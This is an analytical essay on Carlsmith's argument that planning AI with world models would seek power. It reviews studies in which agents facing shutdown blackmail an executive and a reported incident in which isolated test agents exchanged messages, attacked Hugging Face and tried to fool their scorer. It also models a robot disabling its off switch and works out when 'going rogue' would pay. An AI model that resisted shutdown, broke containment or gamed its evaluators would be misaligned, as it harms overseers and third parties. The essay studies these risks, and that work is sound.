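Wide competence is the harder assumption to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. As a rough illustration, suppose a goal repeats one step 500 times. An agent that succeeds at that step 99% as often as the best agent will complete the whole goal less than 1% as often. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But Richens and colleagues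 suggest that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, and imperfect agents of this kind can't maintain any fixed failure rate below 1 as the depth grows.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well at goals that depend only on the door, an observer can use its choices to estimate the door's transition probability accurately, however badly the agent does at everything else. For a low failure rate and $n=100$, their method limits the error to about 0.7%, compared with 5.3% from the original bound. But to check that the agent does well enough at these goals, someone must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. If the agent doesn't do well enough, Lu and colleagues show that an observer can construct a false model of the environment on which its failures would count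 as competence. The observer also can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a bad model or plans badly with a good one.

They tried this in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that planned with an incomplete learned model. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed their check, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. So an agent may have an accurate model of only some parts of its environment, and the theorem supports claims only about the parts where someone has shown the agent is competent. To support a claim of strategic awareness, those parts would have to include the effects of gaining power.

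Cifuentes and Lu's team both keep the assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other. The proof depends on it, because the robot has to return to the door before each new push. Sokoban violates it, since the player can't undo a push into a corner. Some ways of gaining power would satisfy it, such as borrowing extra computing power and giving it back. But an agent can't practise taking permanent control from humans, and neither could a system like MuZero. Competence at goals the agent can attempt repeatedly therefore doesn't guarantee that it would accurately predict the results of taking control.

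## Agents built on language models

Companies now build most AI agents by running a language model in a loop. The model reads its task and a record of what has happened so far, usually writes some reasoning, and then calls a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. A program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model's weights normally don't change during the task, so whatever the agent learns has to be in the record or in files it has saved.

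Carlsmith's loose test for strategic awareness is whether a system could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. Current models can do this. If you ask one about computing power, it will say that it could reason for longer or run more copies of itself. If you ask about avoiding shutdown, it will probably answer that its developer would notice, cut off its access and retrain or withdraw it. Most people would do no better, and Carlsmith requires only roughly human accuracy.

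These answers are more reliable about AI systems in general than about the system giving them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes MIRROR, a benchmark that tested how accurately sixteen models from eight laboratories assess their own abilities. The models failed to predict how they would do on tasks that combine several skills. So a model may correctly describe what usually happens to a system that resists shutdown and still be wrong about its own chances.

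It is still unclear whether such answers guide an agent's actions. A model's sensible reply about shutdown may have no connection to how the model behaves when running a company's email. A prediction could influence an agent's actions inside the network, as the network produces each word, or through the agent's written reasoning.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features (patterns of activity that tend to occur with particular words) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model had identified possible rhymes in advance, although a model that writes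 one word at a time could instead improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed them and strengthened a feature for "green". This changed which word the model was likely to end on, but only if they intervened at the line break. They then let the model rewrite the whole line. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" this way in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It also changed the words leading up to the inserted word. In a poem about moonlight, it added a green meadow. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, though their tools may have missed some.

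This meets the use condition, since a representation of a later word helps select the words before it. It also resembles working backwards from a desired end state, which Carlsmith counts as a form of planning. He also allows plans that don't concern the external environment. But the only outcome in the experiment is a word the model itself will write, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model predicts anything about the poem's reader.

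Other models don't necessarily plan rhymes like this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025) found that a small model, Gemma-2-2B, completes the same sort of poem by improvising. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of many sizes from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. To check whether the models used this information, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because they kept relying on the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of poems, but the contrast between the models is clear.

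*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter standard by requiring a representation to cause both the later word and the words that prepare for it. For instance, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a" before it. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. If planning inside the network usually covers only a few words, an agent that works for hours or days presumably must do most of its planning in writing.

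### Whether written reasoning decides the action

A model might settle on an action first and then write reasons for it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the decision whether to call a tool. They trained linear probes to predict the decision from the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first word of reasoning. On two benchmarks, when comparing a case where the model went on to call a tool with one where it didn't, the probes gave the tool-call case the higher score more than 90% of the time.

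The researchers then tried to change the decision. They calculated the average activations before the model called a tool, $\mu_+$, and before it did not, $\mu_-$, and moved the activations $h$ along the difference:

$$h'=h+\alpha(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

At the greatest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A vector taken from an unrelated decision reversed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally, Qwen3-4B replies that it can't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards calling a tool, its reasoning still included this problem but ended with a decision to set the volume to 100.

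The experiment doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, even though it looks like rationalisation. It is often obvious from a request whether it needs a tool, so an early answer isn't surprising. The early and late probes agreed in just over 80% of cases, so reasoning may have changed some of the others. The researchers also applied the push while the model was writing, so the push may have worked partly through the reasoning. The strongest push reversed 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 18% to 29% when it didn't.

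*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), another study of Qwen3 models, found that some decisions form during the reasoning. Its detector for unnecessary tool calls scored 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cases where the model would fail to make a needed call were already fairly easy to detect from the prompt.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that the instructions surrounding a task give the model a default tendency to call a tool, which the content of the request can suppress. A decision that a model makes before it writes anything could also rest on a prediction, as the Leela chess network's moves sometimes do, but the mechanism described in the paper is simpler. It is closer to Carlsmith's example of pulling a hand away from a stove than to planning a trip.

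Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a decision for which consequences matter more. In a simulated company, an AI agent faces shutdown and could blackmail an executive over an affair. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. They cut each one off at every sentence in turn and had the model continue it 100 times. If $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ with the sentence in place, and $q(x)$ is its probability when the sentence's content never appears, then the sentence's effect is

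$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The outcomes ranged from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. Models often restate an idea after someone deletes it, so this measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returned.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had effects of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an effect of that size would change their probabilities by no more than a few percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. One was a proposal to tell the executive by email that the affair will come out, which makes sense only if the threat would change what he does. But such a sentence could make the email more likely simply because models tend to do what they have just written. The study doesn't separate the effect of the proposal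 from the effect of the prediction behind it.

Macar and colleagues also added sentences, such as ones that expressed doubt or mentioned consequences. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other pieces of reasoning had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The floor-plan test could therefore mislead when used on an agent. If you write a false prediction into the agent's reasoning and it carries on as before, it may have ignored your sentence only because it was out of place.

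*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that giving agents a channel for escalating the problem reduced blackmail across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%. The agents may have compared the expected outcomes of each option, or they may simply have taken the acceptable option once it was available.

### Agents with an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested the use condition more directly by giving agents a perfect model of their environment. In four tasks, including Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm, the agent chose an action at each step and decided whether to take it in the real environment or try it in an exact copy.

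Most of the nine models did worse on average when the simulator was available, by up to 5%, but the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time, and agents misused its predictions in about 15% of cases. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

An agent with this simulator has a queryable model by any standard, since it can query the simulator about any action and get the correct result. An agent that never does so doesn't meet the use condition. But it may still act on predictions of its own, so not using the simulator isn't evidence that it acts without any. Among the GPT models, the larger ones used the simulator less often, which Qian and colleagues attribute to confidence in their own reasoning. That confidence wasn't always justified, since GPT-5 solved only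 6% of the Sokoban puzzles without the simulator. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use such tools much better.

### The July 2026 incident

More recent evidence comes from a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

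METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found in about 1,300 records of these agents' actions and reasoning. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers had an AI model classify the reasons, sometimes several per agent, that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest time.

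| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score their work, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
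| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of them therefore gave a reason connected with their task. But METR found that they often had no clear account of how the attack would help, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. One of the attack's main coordinators made a prediction, though a vague one, when it wrote that the platform might hold records of earlier attempts and that even failed ones could contain new ideas.

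The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the data the test asked for. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could simply have submitted their answers. Their model of the scorer was wrong, but it strongly influenced what they did. On the account of agency in Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, an agent has to act on some model of the world, but the model needn't be correct.

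Some of the decisions METR describes look much more like planning. One agent had prepared an experiment that would have given the others information about the scorer. Shortly before submitting its work, it wrote that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing its own task, so it called the experiment off. The agent acted on a result it had not experienced, which is better evidence of prediction than the attack's technical successes. The group could have achieved much of this success by trial and error, because hundreds of agents were trying different things and sharing what worked.

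The agents also dealt with losses that none of them could learn from alone. One volunteered for a risky test, and its run ended permanently. The others warned against repeating the test and became much more cautious. They were less successful at explaining why their computers sometimes restarted. They first suspected a lack of memory, but dropped the idea when the computers kept restarting even with enough memory. Later they saw patterns that weren't there and predicted restarts that didn't happen. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling for systems that revise their own models when predictions fail. The agents did some of this, but not reliably.

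The agents coordinated through assignments, vetoes and rules about who controlled shared resources. One agent gave about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and directed hundreds of others. The agent that had started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task but a much larger remaining budget, and wrote that the newcomer "can take over research". This is close to Carlsmith's question about computing power, because the agent represented what more resources would make possible and acted on it. Other agents with little budget left took on dangerous experiments because they had less to lose.

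There is less evidence that they predicted how people would respond. In its searches, METR found that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated checks but rarely about avoiding detection by humans. Between three and six agents considered reporting what was happening, but none reported it. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, one of them guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An agent that can explain in conversation how a company would respond to a break-in may not use that knowledge while carrying one out.

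Many agents recognised that something was wrong and wrote that the attack was outside their task, but most continued. Written objections occasionally changed what happened. In one case, an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read and summarize the transcripts, which were often millions of words or word fragments long. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to accept the perspective of the agent they were reading about. The summaries may have made the planning look more coherent than it was.

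### The case that causal models are largely absent

Upreti and colleagues take a much less favourable view of current agents. They divide an agent's world model into seven parts, including facts about the world, the effects of tools, the agent's own abilities and a causal model for working out what would have happened in other circumstances. They say the causal model is "largely absent" from current agents, and that agents' representations of problems are implicit and unstable. They count information as part of the world model only if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions, which is similar to the use condition.

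They illustrate the problem with an imagined coding agent. It corrects a comparison in a program, gets a different error, edits the file again and accidentally restores the original mistake. Then it reports success without running the test. They also cite a benchmark of long tasks, where agents completed at most half of the easy tasks and less than a tenth of the hardest.

But Upreti and colleagues report no new experiments, and they cite only one paper, from 2025, for the claim "largely absent". Their profiles of different kinds of agent are illustrative estimates. They recommend storing causal knowledge in an explicit graph, which would make it easier to inspect. An agent without such a graph may still have causal knowledge in its weights and its written reasoning, and Carlsmith doesn't require that knowledge to take any particular form.

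The behavior of the July 2026 agents is hard to reconcile with "largely absent". They worked for days on projects with many dependent steps, designed experiments to distinguish between explanations, and sometimes declined to act because of what they expected to happen. "Unstable" describes them better, since the same group of agents that carefully weighed one risk could announce a plan, give others about 40 seconds to object, and then go ahead. Even the AI agents that METR used for its analysis overlooked a large amount of data and invented differences between two datasets. An agent that uses its model of the world well at one step and ignores it at the next still has a model, but observers can't rely on that model to predict what the agent will do.

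### Predictions written out in text

Suppose an agent is choosing between actions $a$ and $b$. Given its record so far, $h$, it writes a prediction of what each would lead to, $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$, and then chooses according to

$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid h,\hat y_a,\hat y_b).$$

The model of the world is whatever in the network allows it to produce the written predictions, which are answers to the agent's queries. The agent can ask about actions it hasn't tried and chain its predictions, as the queryable-model reading requires. Chu and colleagues list simulation in text as an established sense of "world model".

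A language model writes what is likely to appear in such a text, which may not be what would happen, but this only makes its model of the world less accurate. A more serious objection is that an agent may write a prediction only for an action it has already chosen. The agent that turned up the volume for "Baby Shark" wrote something that resembled reasoning about what to do, but the researchers' push had biased its decision. In that case, the sentence resulted from the choice, and the agent didn't use it to answer any question.

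A written prediction counts towards planning only if the choice depends on it. This can vary within a single task. Chu and colleagues note that the same system may compare simulated futures at one moment and just react at the next. A researcher could test for this by replacing a prediction with a different one that the model might have written and checking whether the action changes. For the agent that called off its experiment, the researcher could change the 20% risk to 1% and see whether it went ahead with the experiment. METR couldn't run such a test on the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it.

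## Which reading the power-seeking argument needs

An agent whose choices depend on its predictions meets the use condition, but it raises the concern in Carlsmith's report only if some of those predictions are about power. Carlsmith makes this connection in his section on instrumental convergence. His hypothesis is that if an APS system sometimes misbehaves because of problems with its objectives, and the misbehaviour involves strategically aware planning, then "in general and by default" we should expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs too.

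His reason is that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. A planner with problematic objectives will usually have some incentive to gain it, and strategic awareness puts the planner in a position to notice and respond. He then spells out the prediction that the argument has to support. In a given circumstance, we should expect power-seeking by default if:

- the system would be planning in pursuit of problematic objectives,
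- seeking power would promote those objectives, and
- the models it uses in planning "put it in a position to recognize this".

We can call the last of these the recognition condition. Carlsmith's example of misbehaviour without power-seeking shows why he includes it. An AI system runs an electrical grid, and in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't hacking into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resisting engineers who try to take it off the grid. To do those things as part of a plan, it would have to represent them as ways of keeping town A supplied.

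Any of the three readings suits the argument if every system that has and uses a model in that sense, including a model of what power would do for it, meets the recognition condition. If some of these systems don't, the definition under that reading covers systems for which the prediction has no support.

### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a delivery robot completes 70% of its deliveries. An operator sometimes switches it off on the way, and then it delivers nothing. If it disabled the switch before setting out, it would complete 90%. These figures fit together if the operator interrupts two journeys in nine, whether or not they were going well, since

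$$0.9\times\left(1-\tfrac{2}{9}\right)=0.7.$$

The robot never disabled the switch in training. Its only objective is to complete deliveries, though its designers also wanted it to leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch would help it complete deliveries, so whether we should expect the robot to do this depends on its model of the world.

A *tracking robot* has an internal state that accurately records where the operator is. Training may have connected this state to useful behaviour, such as taking the back corridor when the operator is at the front desk. But nothing in the robot represents what disabling the switch would do. It could record the operator's position to the centimetre, and even how likely an interruption is, without representing any way to prevent one. The robot therefore has a model on the tracking reading but fails the recognition condition.

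A *list robot* stores the success rate of each action it has tried: 70% for the front corridor and 65% for the back. It compares them and takes the front corridor. This is very simple planning, and the list is a world model on the action-outcome reading. The robot can't consider disabling the switch, because the list has no entry for it. But if the robot accidentally knocked the switch's cable loose on ten journeys and completed nine of them, the list would gain an entry of 90%, and the robot would start pulling the cable out. A list can therefore support power-seeking, but only of kinds already on it, and in this case the designers would have had ten chances to notice the loose cable.

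A *querying robot* can work out the results of actions it has never tried. During repairs, it has learned that the switch does nothing when its cable is out. On its own journeys, it has learned that it completes 90% of deliveries when nobody interrupts. It combines the two to predict that it would complete 90% of deliveries if it pulled out the cable, and it prefers this to 70%. It therefore meets the recognition condition before it has touched the switch. Its prediction about this action must be right, though, and a model like MuZero's, which learns to predict rewards for familiar behaviour, might give an untried action almost any value. The robot must also consult the model. If only an outsider could extract the model from the robot's choices, the robot itself could not recognise anything.

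Finally, a *reactive robot* makes no predictions. Its designers trained it to clean machinery and rewarded it for disabling each machine's switch before it started cleaning. Now it disables any switch it sees, including its own.

In an ordinary building, the reactive robot and the querying robot behave alike. They behave differently if we change how the switch is set up. Suppose the same cable also powers a lift that the robot needs, so pulling it would reduce completed deliveries to 40%. Or suppose the robot has no switch and the operator carries a remote control instead. The table assumes that the querying robot's model includes the lift and the remote.

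| Robot | Ordinary building | Cable also powers the lift | Operator has a remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone | Ignores the remote |
| List | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone | Ignores the remote |
| Querying | Disables the switch | Leaves the switch alone | Hides the remote or blocks its signal |
| Reactive | Disables the switch | Disables the switch and gets stuck | Ignores the remote |

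Carlsmith predicts that a system will seek power where power would promote its objectives. Of these four, only the querying robot fits that description in all three buildings. Treating the reactive robot as a planner works in the ordinary building but fails in the other two, so it doesn't meet the close-enough standard if that standard covers all three buildings.

The argument therefore needs the queryable-model reading for kinds of power-seeking that a system hasn't tried. The later premises concern the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which no system can practise. But the queryable model can be quite limited. The robot needed only two facts and a way to combine them, and it could fail every question unrelated to switches.

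### Power-seeking without a model

The reactive robot raises the question of whether power-seeking needs a model at all. Keeping your queen helps with nearly any plan in chess, which makes it a small example of an instrumentally convergent goal. In Garfinkel's example from Open Philanthropy's form, a chess program learns to protect its queen just by playing. When the program loses its queen early, it usually loses the game, and training makes the moves that lost the queen less likely. The program never has to predict what would happen if it lost the queen. Garfinkel seems to have concluded that instrumental convergence should have much the same implications for behaviour learned from experience as for behaviour that comes from planning.

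Carlsmith gives a possible example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps they could move and lock in place. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to use the blocks to shut themselves in a room, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp into the room and lock it there. Both teams learned to control resources, although OpenAI never directly rewarded them for it. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to them, and they could have learned all this by trial and error.

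The usefulness of power can therefore affect what a system does either because power led to reward in training or because the system predicts that power would help now. Without a model of the world, only the history of rewards matters, and designers have a good deal of control over that history.

Garfinkel illustrated this with a toy car that can't plan. At the first step it turns its engine on or leaves it off, and if the engine is on, it can change its speed at each later step. With five choices at each of ten later steps, for example, the car could make nearly ten million different journeys with the engine on and only one with it off. Nearly any objective concerning the car's journey would favour turning the engine on. But if people consistently give the car negative feedback for doing so, it will soon learn to leave the engine off. Finer control of the speed would add many more journeys,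 and so make the engine even more useful, but it would be no harder to teach the car to leave the engine off. He acknowledged that the car is about the simplest case possible, and that planning might make a difference.

In footnote 87 of the report, Carlsmith gives his own version of the argument that doesn't rely on planning, drawing on a discussion with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The first premise is that the system behaves in ways that promote outcomes of some type, $X$, in a wide range of complex circumstances. The second is that we should expect this behaviour to generalise to circumstance $C$. The third is that seeking power in $C$ would promote $X$. The conclusion is that we should expect the system to seek power in $C$. The second premise replaces the recognition condition.

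Suppose that a robot has practised in thousands of buildings, where it learned to move chairs, hold lift doors and unplug barriers. An off switch also stops deliveries, so the robot may disable that too. But if its trainers penalised it whenever they saw it touch the operator's equipment, it may have learned to clear every obstacle except the operator's, which weakens the prediction that it would disable the switch. Carlsmith raises this difficulty himself. Designers can select against the power-seeking they observe, and he asks how far this would also remove a system's responsiveness to the usefulness of power in situations they haven't observed.

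The premise about generalisation also needs an explanation. A barrier in a corridor and a switch in an office look nothing alike, but they have the same effect on deliveries. If the robot treats them alike without having practised on switches, one natural explanation is that something inside it computes this effect, in which case it has a queryable model after all. Carlsmith's footnote leaves open whether a general ability to bring about some outcome tends to require planning and strategic awareness. If it does require them, the two versions of the argument apply to much the same systems, but in the footnote's version we would infer the model from the system's broad competence instead of assuming it at the start.

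Carlsmith said in the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he prefers versions of the argument that include planning. He accepts that training could give a system "sphex-ish heuristics" that favour power-seeking (Sphex wasps are known for repeating a fixed routine even when it no longer serves a purpose). But he imagines a power-seeking AI system modelling the world to achieve its goals and noticing, as it does so, that power would help.

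This is partly a report of what he finds plausible, but he also describes a case that gives a better reason. Suppose designers have built several planners and none has sought power. They then train a new one that can run more sophisticated simulations, and on some inputs it works out that it would benefit from seeking power or deceiving its designers. Two delivery robots with the same objective and the same past rewards could differ in this way if the older one's model covers only the corridors and the newer one's also covers the operator and the cable. We could then infer little about what the newer robot will do from the older one's perfect record with the switch. The designers could have foreseen the problem with the reactive robot, because it disabled switches throughout its training.

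Garfinkel disagreed with Carlsmith about what planning is, but gave a related reason to think it might increase the risk. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he imagined a Bond villain who couldn't plan a takeover of the world and had to learn it the way people learn to ride a bike. Somebody would surely notice the failed attempts. But if a system can rehearse in an internal simulation that nobody knows how to interpret, its failed attempts may all go unseen. Both men therefore think a model matters partly because a system can use it to arrive at harmful behaviour without practising it in public. The list robot can't do this, which is another reason to think the action-outcome reading is too weak for the argument.

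### Sliding between weak and strong readings

Carlsmith thinks this is one of the parts of his argument where his concepts are most likely to mislead. The prediction of power-seeking requires fairly robust planning and strategic awareness. He warns that the prediction may not hold for "sufficiently weak/loose versions of those concepts", and that someone could switch between weak and strong versions in the course of their reasoning.

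He has tried to guard against this by building something like the validity of the prediction into his definitions. He told Garfinkel the same thing on Open Philanthropy's form, writing that a system that uses strategically aware models to achieve its objectives is "by (intentional) definition" in a position to notice and respond to incentives to gain power. This makes the recognition condition easy to satisfy, but it also makes it harder to show that people will build APS systems. If a system counts as an APS system only when it can notice such incentives, the evidence has to show that people will build systems with that ability, and finding some sort of world model inside a network isn't enough.

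On the tracking reading, it is plausible that AI systems with models of the world are already common, since Othello-GPT encodes the board and a model trained on taxi journeys tracks which street corner it has reached. The claim that a planner with a model of the world would predict that it could achieve more by disabling its off switch is plausible on the queryable-model reading. Neither reading makes both claims plausible. Someone who uses the first claim to argue that APS systems can't be far away, and the second to argue that they would be dangerous, might switch readings without noticing.

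Some invented probabilities show how much this can matter. Let $W$ be the event that people build APS systems in the weak sense and $S$ the event that they build them in the strong sense. Let $D$ be the event that systems of the strong kind seek power in dangerous ways. Suppose that $P(W)=0.9$, $P(S)=0.5$ and $P(D\mid S)=0.4$. The probability of dangerous power-seeking by strong systems is then

$$P(S)\,P(D\mid S)=0.5\times 0.4=0.2.$$

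Someone who uses the weak sense in the first probability and the strong sense in the second will calculate $P(W)\,P(D\mid S)=0.36$ instead, which is too high by a factor of $P(W)/P(S)$, here 1.8. Systems that have only the weak kind of model might be dangerous in other ways, but that would need a separate estimate and argument.

A critic can make the opposite mistake. The critic first uses the weak sense of "model of the world" to argue that world models are harmless, since even thermostats have them. The critic then switches to a very strong sense and says that no AI system has a *real* model of the world, because none can simulate the world in detail. Combining the low risk from weak models with the low probability of very strong ones makes the danger look smaller than it would on either reading alone.

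Keeping to the strong reading throughout makes the first two premises harder to defend. Carlsmith lists translation and protein classification among the tasks that don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI had reached in 2021. He allows that most of the work of automating advanced capabilities might not need them either. He expects people to build APS systems anyway, mainly because they would be useful, but says it would be a substantial comfort if they weren't uniquely useful.

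But the tasks for which planning seems most useful, such as Carlsmith's example of building a car on a new planet, also favour the strong reading, because they involve things that nobody has tried. It is still uncertain whether a system's model would extend to people and power. A model good enough for designing a car needn't include what an operator would do if the off switch stopped working.

Garfinkel, who was generally more optimistic than Carlsmith, thought it would probably be very hard to keep such things out. An autonomous weapons system, for instance, has to predict what happens when it kills people. It may be difficult to build one that does this well but can't predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from switching it off.

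Philosophers have found a similar shift in arguments about intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an objection by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept that the thesis might be true if intelligence means skill at finding means to an end. But they argue that AI would threaten humanity only if its intelligence also included reflecting on its own goals, and that a system that could do this would not keep just any goal. Bales and colleagues reply that there are clear historical examples of people who threatened much of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

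If that reply is right, the narrower kind of intelligence is dangerous enough for the argument to work without the richer kind. No similar reply works for the weak readings of "model", because the tracking robot and the list robot can't tell that disabling the switch would help, so they leave it alone.

### How Carlsmith restated the conditions

Carlsmith's later versions of the argument state more explicitly what the system has to work out. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* focuses on the extreme case of an AI system that tries to take over the world. Carlsmith assumes that such a system chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover, and that its view of its chances is reasonably accurate. The assumption about prediction rules out anything like the reactive robot, however much power it happened to gain.

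The system must be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour, and it must be coherent enough to carry out its plan without switching to a conflicting priority halfway through. It must also include takeover among the plans it considers, which Carlsmith calls "takeover-inclusive search". Strategic awareness is now part of this search rather than a separate requirement, because a system has to know a good deal about the world to recognise routes to takeover and what it would gain from them.

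Carlsmith's 2025 essay broadens this to the "consideration of rogue options", where going rogue means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways. The model has to be sophisticated enough for the system to recognise ways to gain such power and the possible benefits of having it. Power-seeking also requires the system to query the model about one of these options, and its search may never reach them. The querying robot might be able to predict what would happen if it pulled out the cable, but if its planner considers only routes through the building, it will never make that prediction.

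A system might fail to consider a rogue plan for two reasons. The plan may be so bad by the system's own standards that the system would have rejected it anyway, just as most people never consider embezzling from their employer and would refuse if they did. Or the system may have overlooked a plan it would have chosen. Carlsmith compares this with a sociopath who feels no guilt but has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour. He finds it more worrying to rely on such oversights, since our safety would depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

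In 2021 he had already considered planners whose search leaves out power-seeking. The grid system might plan cleverly to supply town A but never evaluate a plan that involves gaining power. He thought training might produce such a system, because it would presumably select strongly against any power-seeking the designers could see. But the system would have to perform what he called "a delicate dance", in which it keeps passing over something its own model represents as useful.

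The later versions also add conditions that have nothing to do with the world model. The system must care about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period for power to be worth having. A system that has to finish a piece of code in ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers for extra processing power. Going rogue must also be the better choice overall. Carlsmith says he was too vague about instrumental convergence in some of his earlier work, where it was easy to move from having *some* incentive to seek power to deciding to seek it.

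He breaks the decision into parts without writing a formula, but a simple version would be that going rogue is worthwhile if

$$p\,(A-I)-(1-p)\,F>B.$$

Here $p$ is the system's estimate of its chance of success, $A$ is the value of the power it would gain, and $I$ is how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way. $F$ is how bad it would be to try and fail, and $B$ is the value of the best alternative that doesn't involve going rogue.

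For the querying robot, $B$ is 0.7 and $A$ is 0.9. So far we have assumed that it would certainly succeed in disabling the switch. Suppose instead that it might get caught, in which case the operator would take it out of service and it would deliver nothing ($F=0$). If the robot has no objection to pulling out the cable ($I=0$), it should try only if its chance of success is above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. If its objection is 0.1, the chance has to be above 87.5%. If its objection is 0.2, which equals the whole gain from disabling the switch, even certain success wouldn't make the attempt worthwhile.

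This calculation needs a better model than the original example did. To estimate $p$, the robot has to predict whether the operator would notice the loose cable, and to know $F$, it has to predict what she would do about it. A robot that can predict only that the switch won't work without its cable might make an attempt that was bound to fail.

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments about AI risk avoid most of these complications by assuming a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. In that case, $p$ is close to 1 and failure hardly matters. If the system objects to lying, it can look for a route that involves nothing it counts as a lie. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough for it to try. But if takeover is difficult or there are few ways to do it, the system's fear of failure and its objections to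 particular methods may well determine whether it tries.

### From recognising an incentive to acting on it

Thorstad argues that we can't conclude that a system will seek power just because it can predict the results of untried ways of gaining power, considers them, and correctly judges how they would affect its objectives. In his view, people often confuse three claims that are all called instrumental convergence.

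- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

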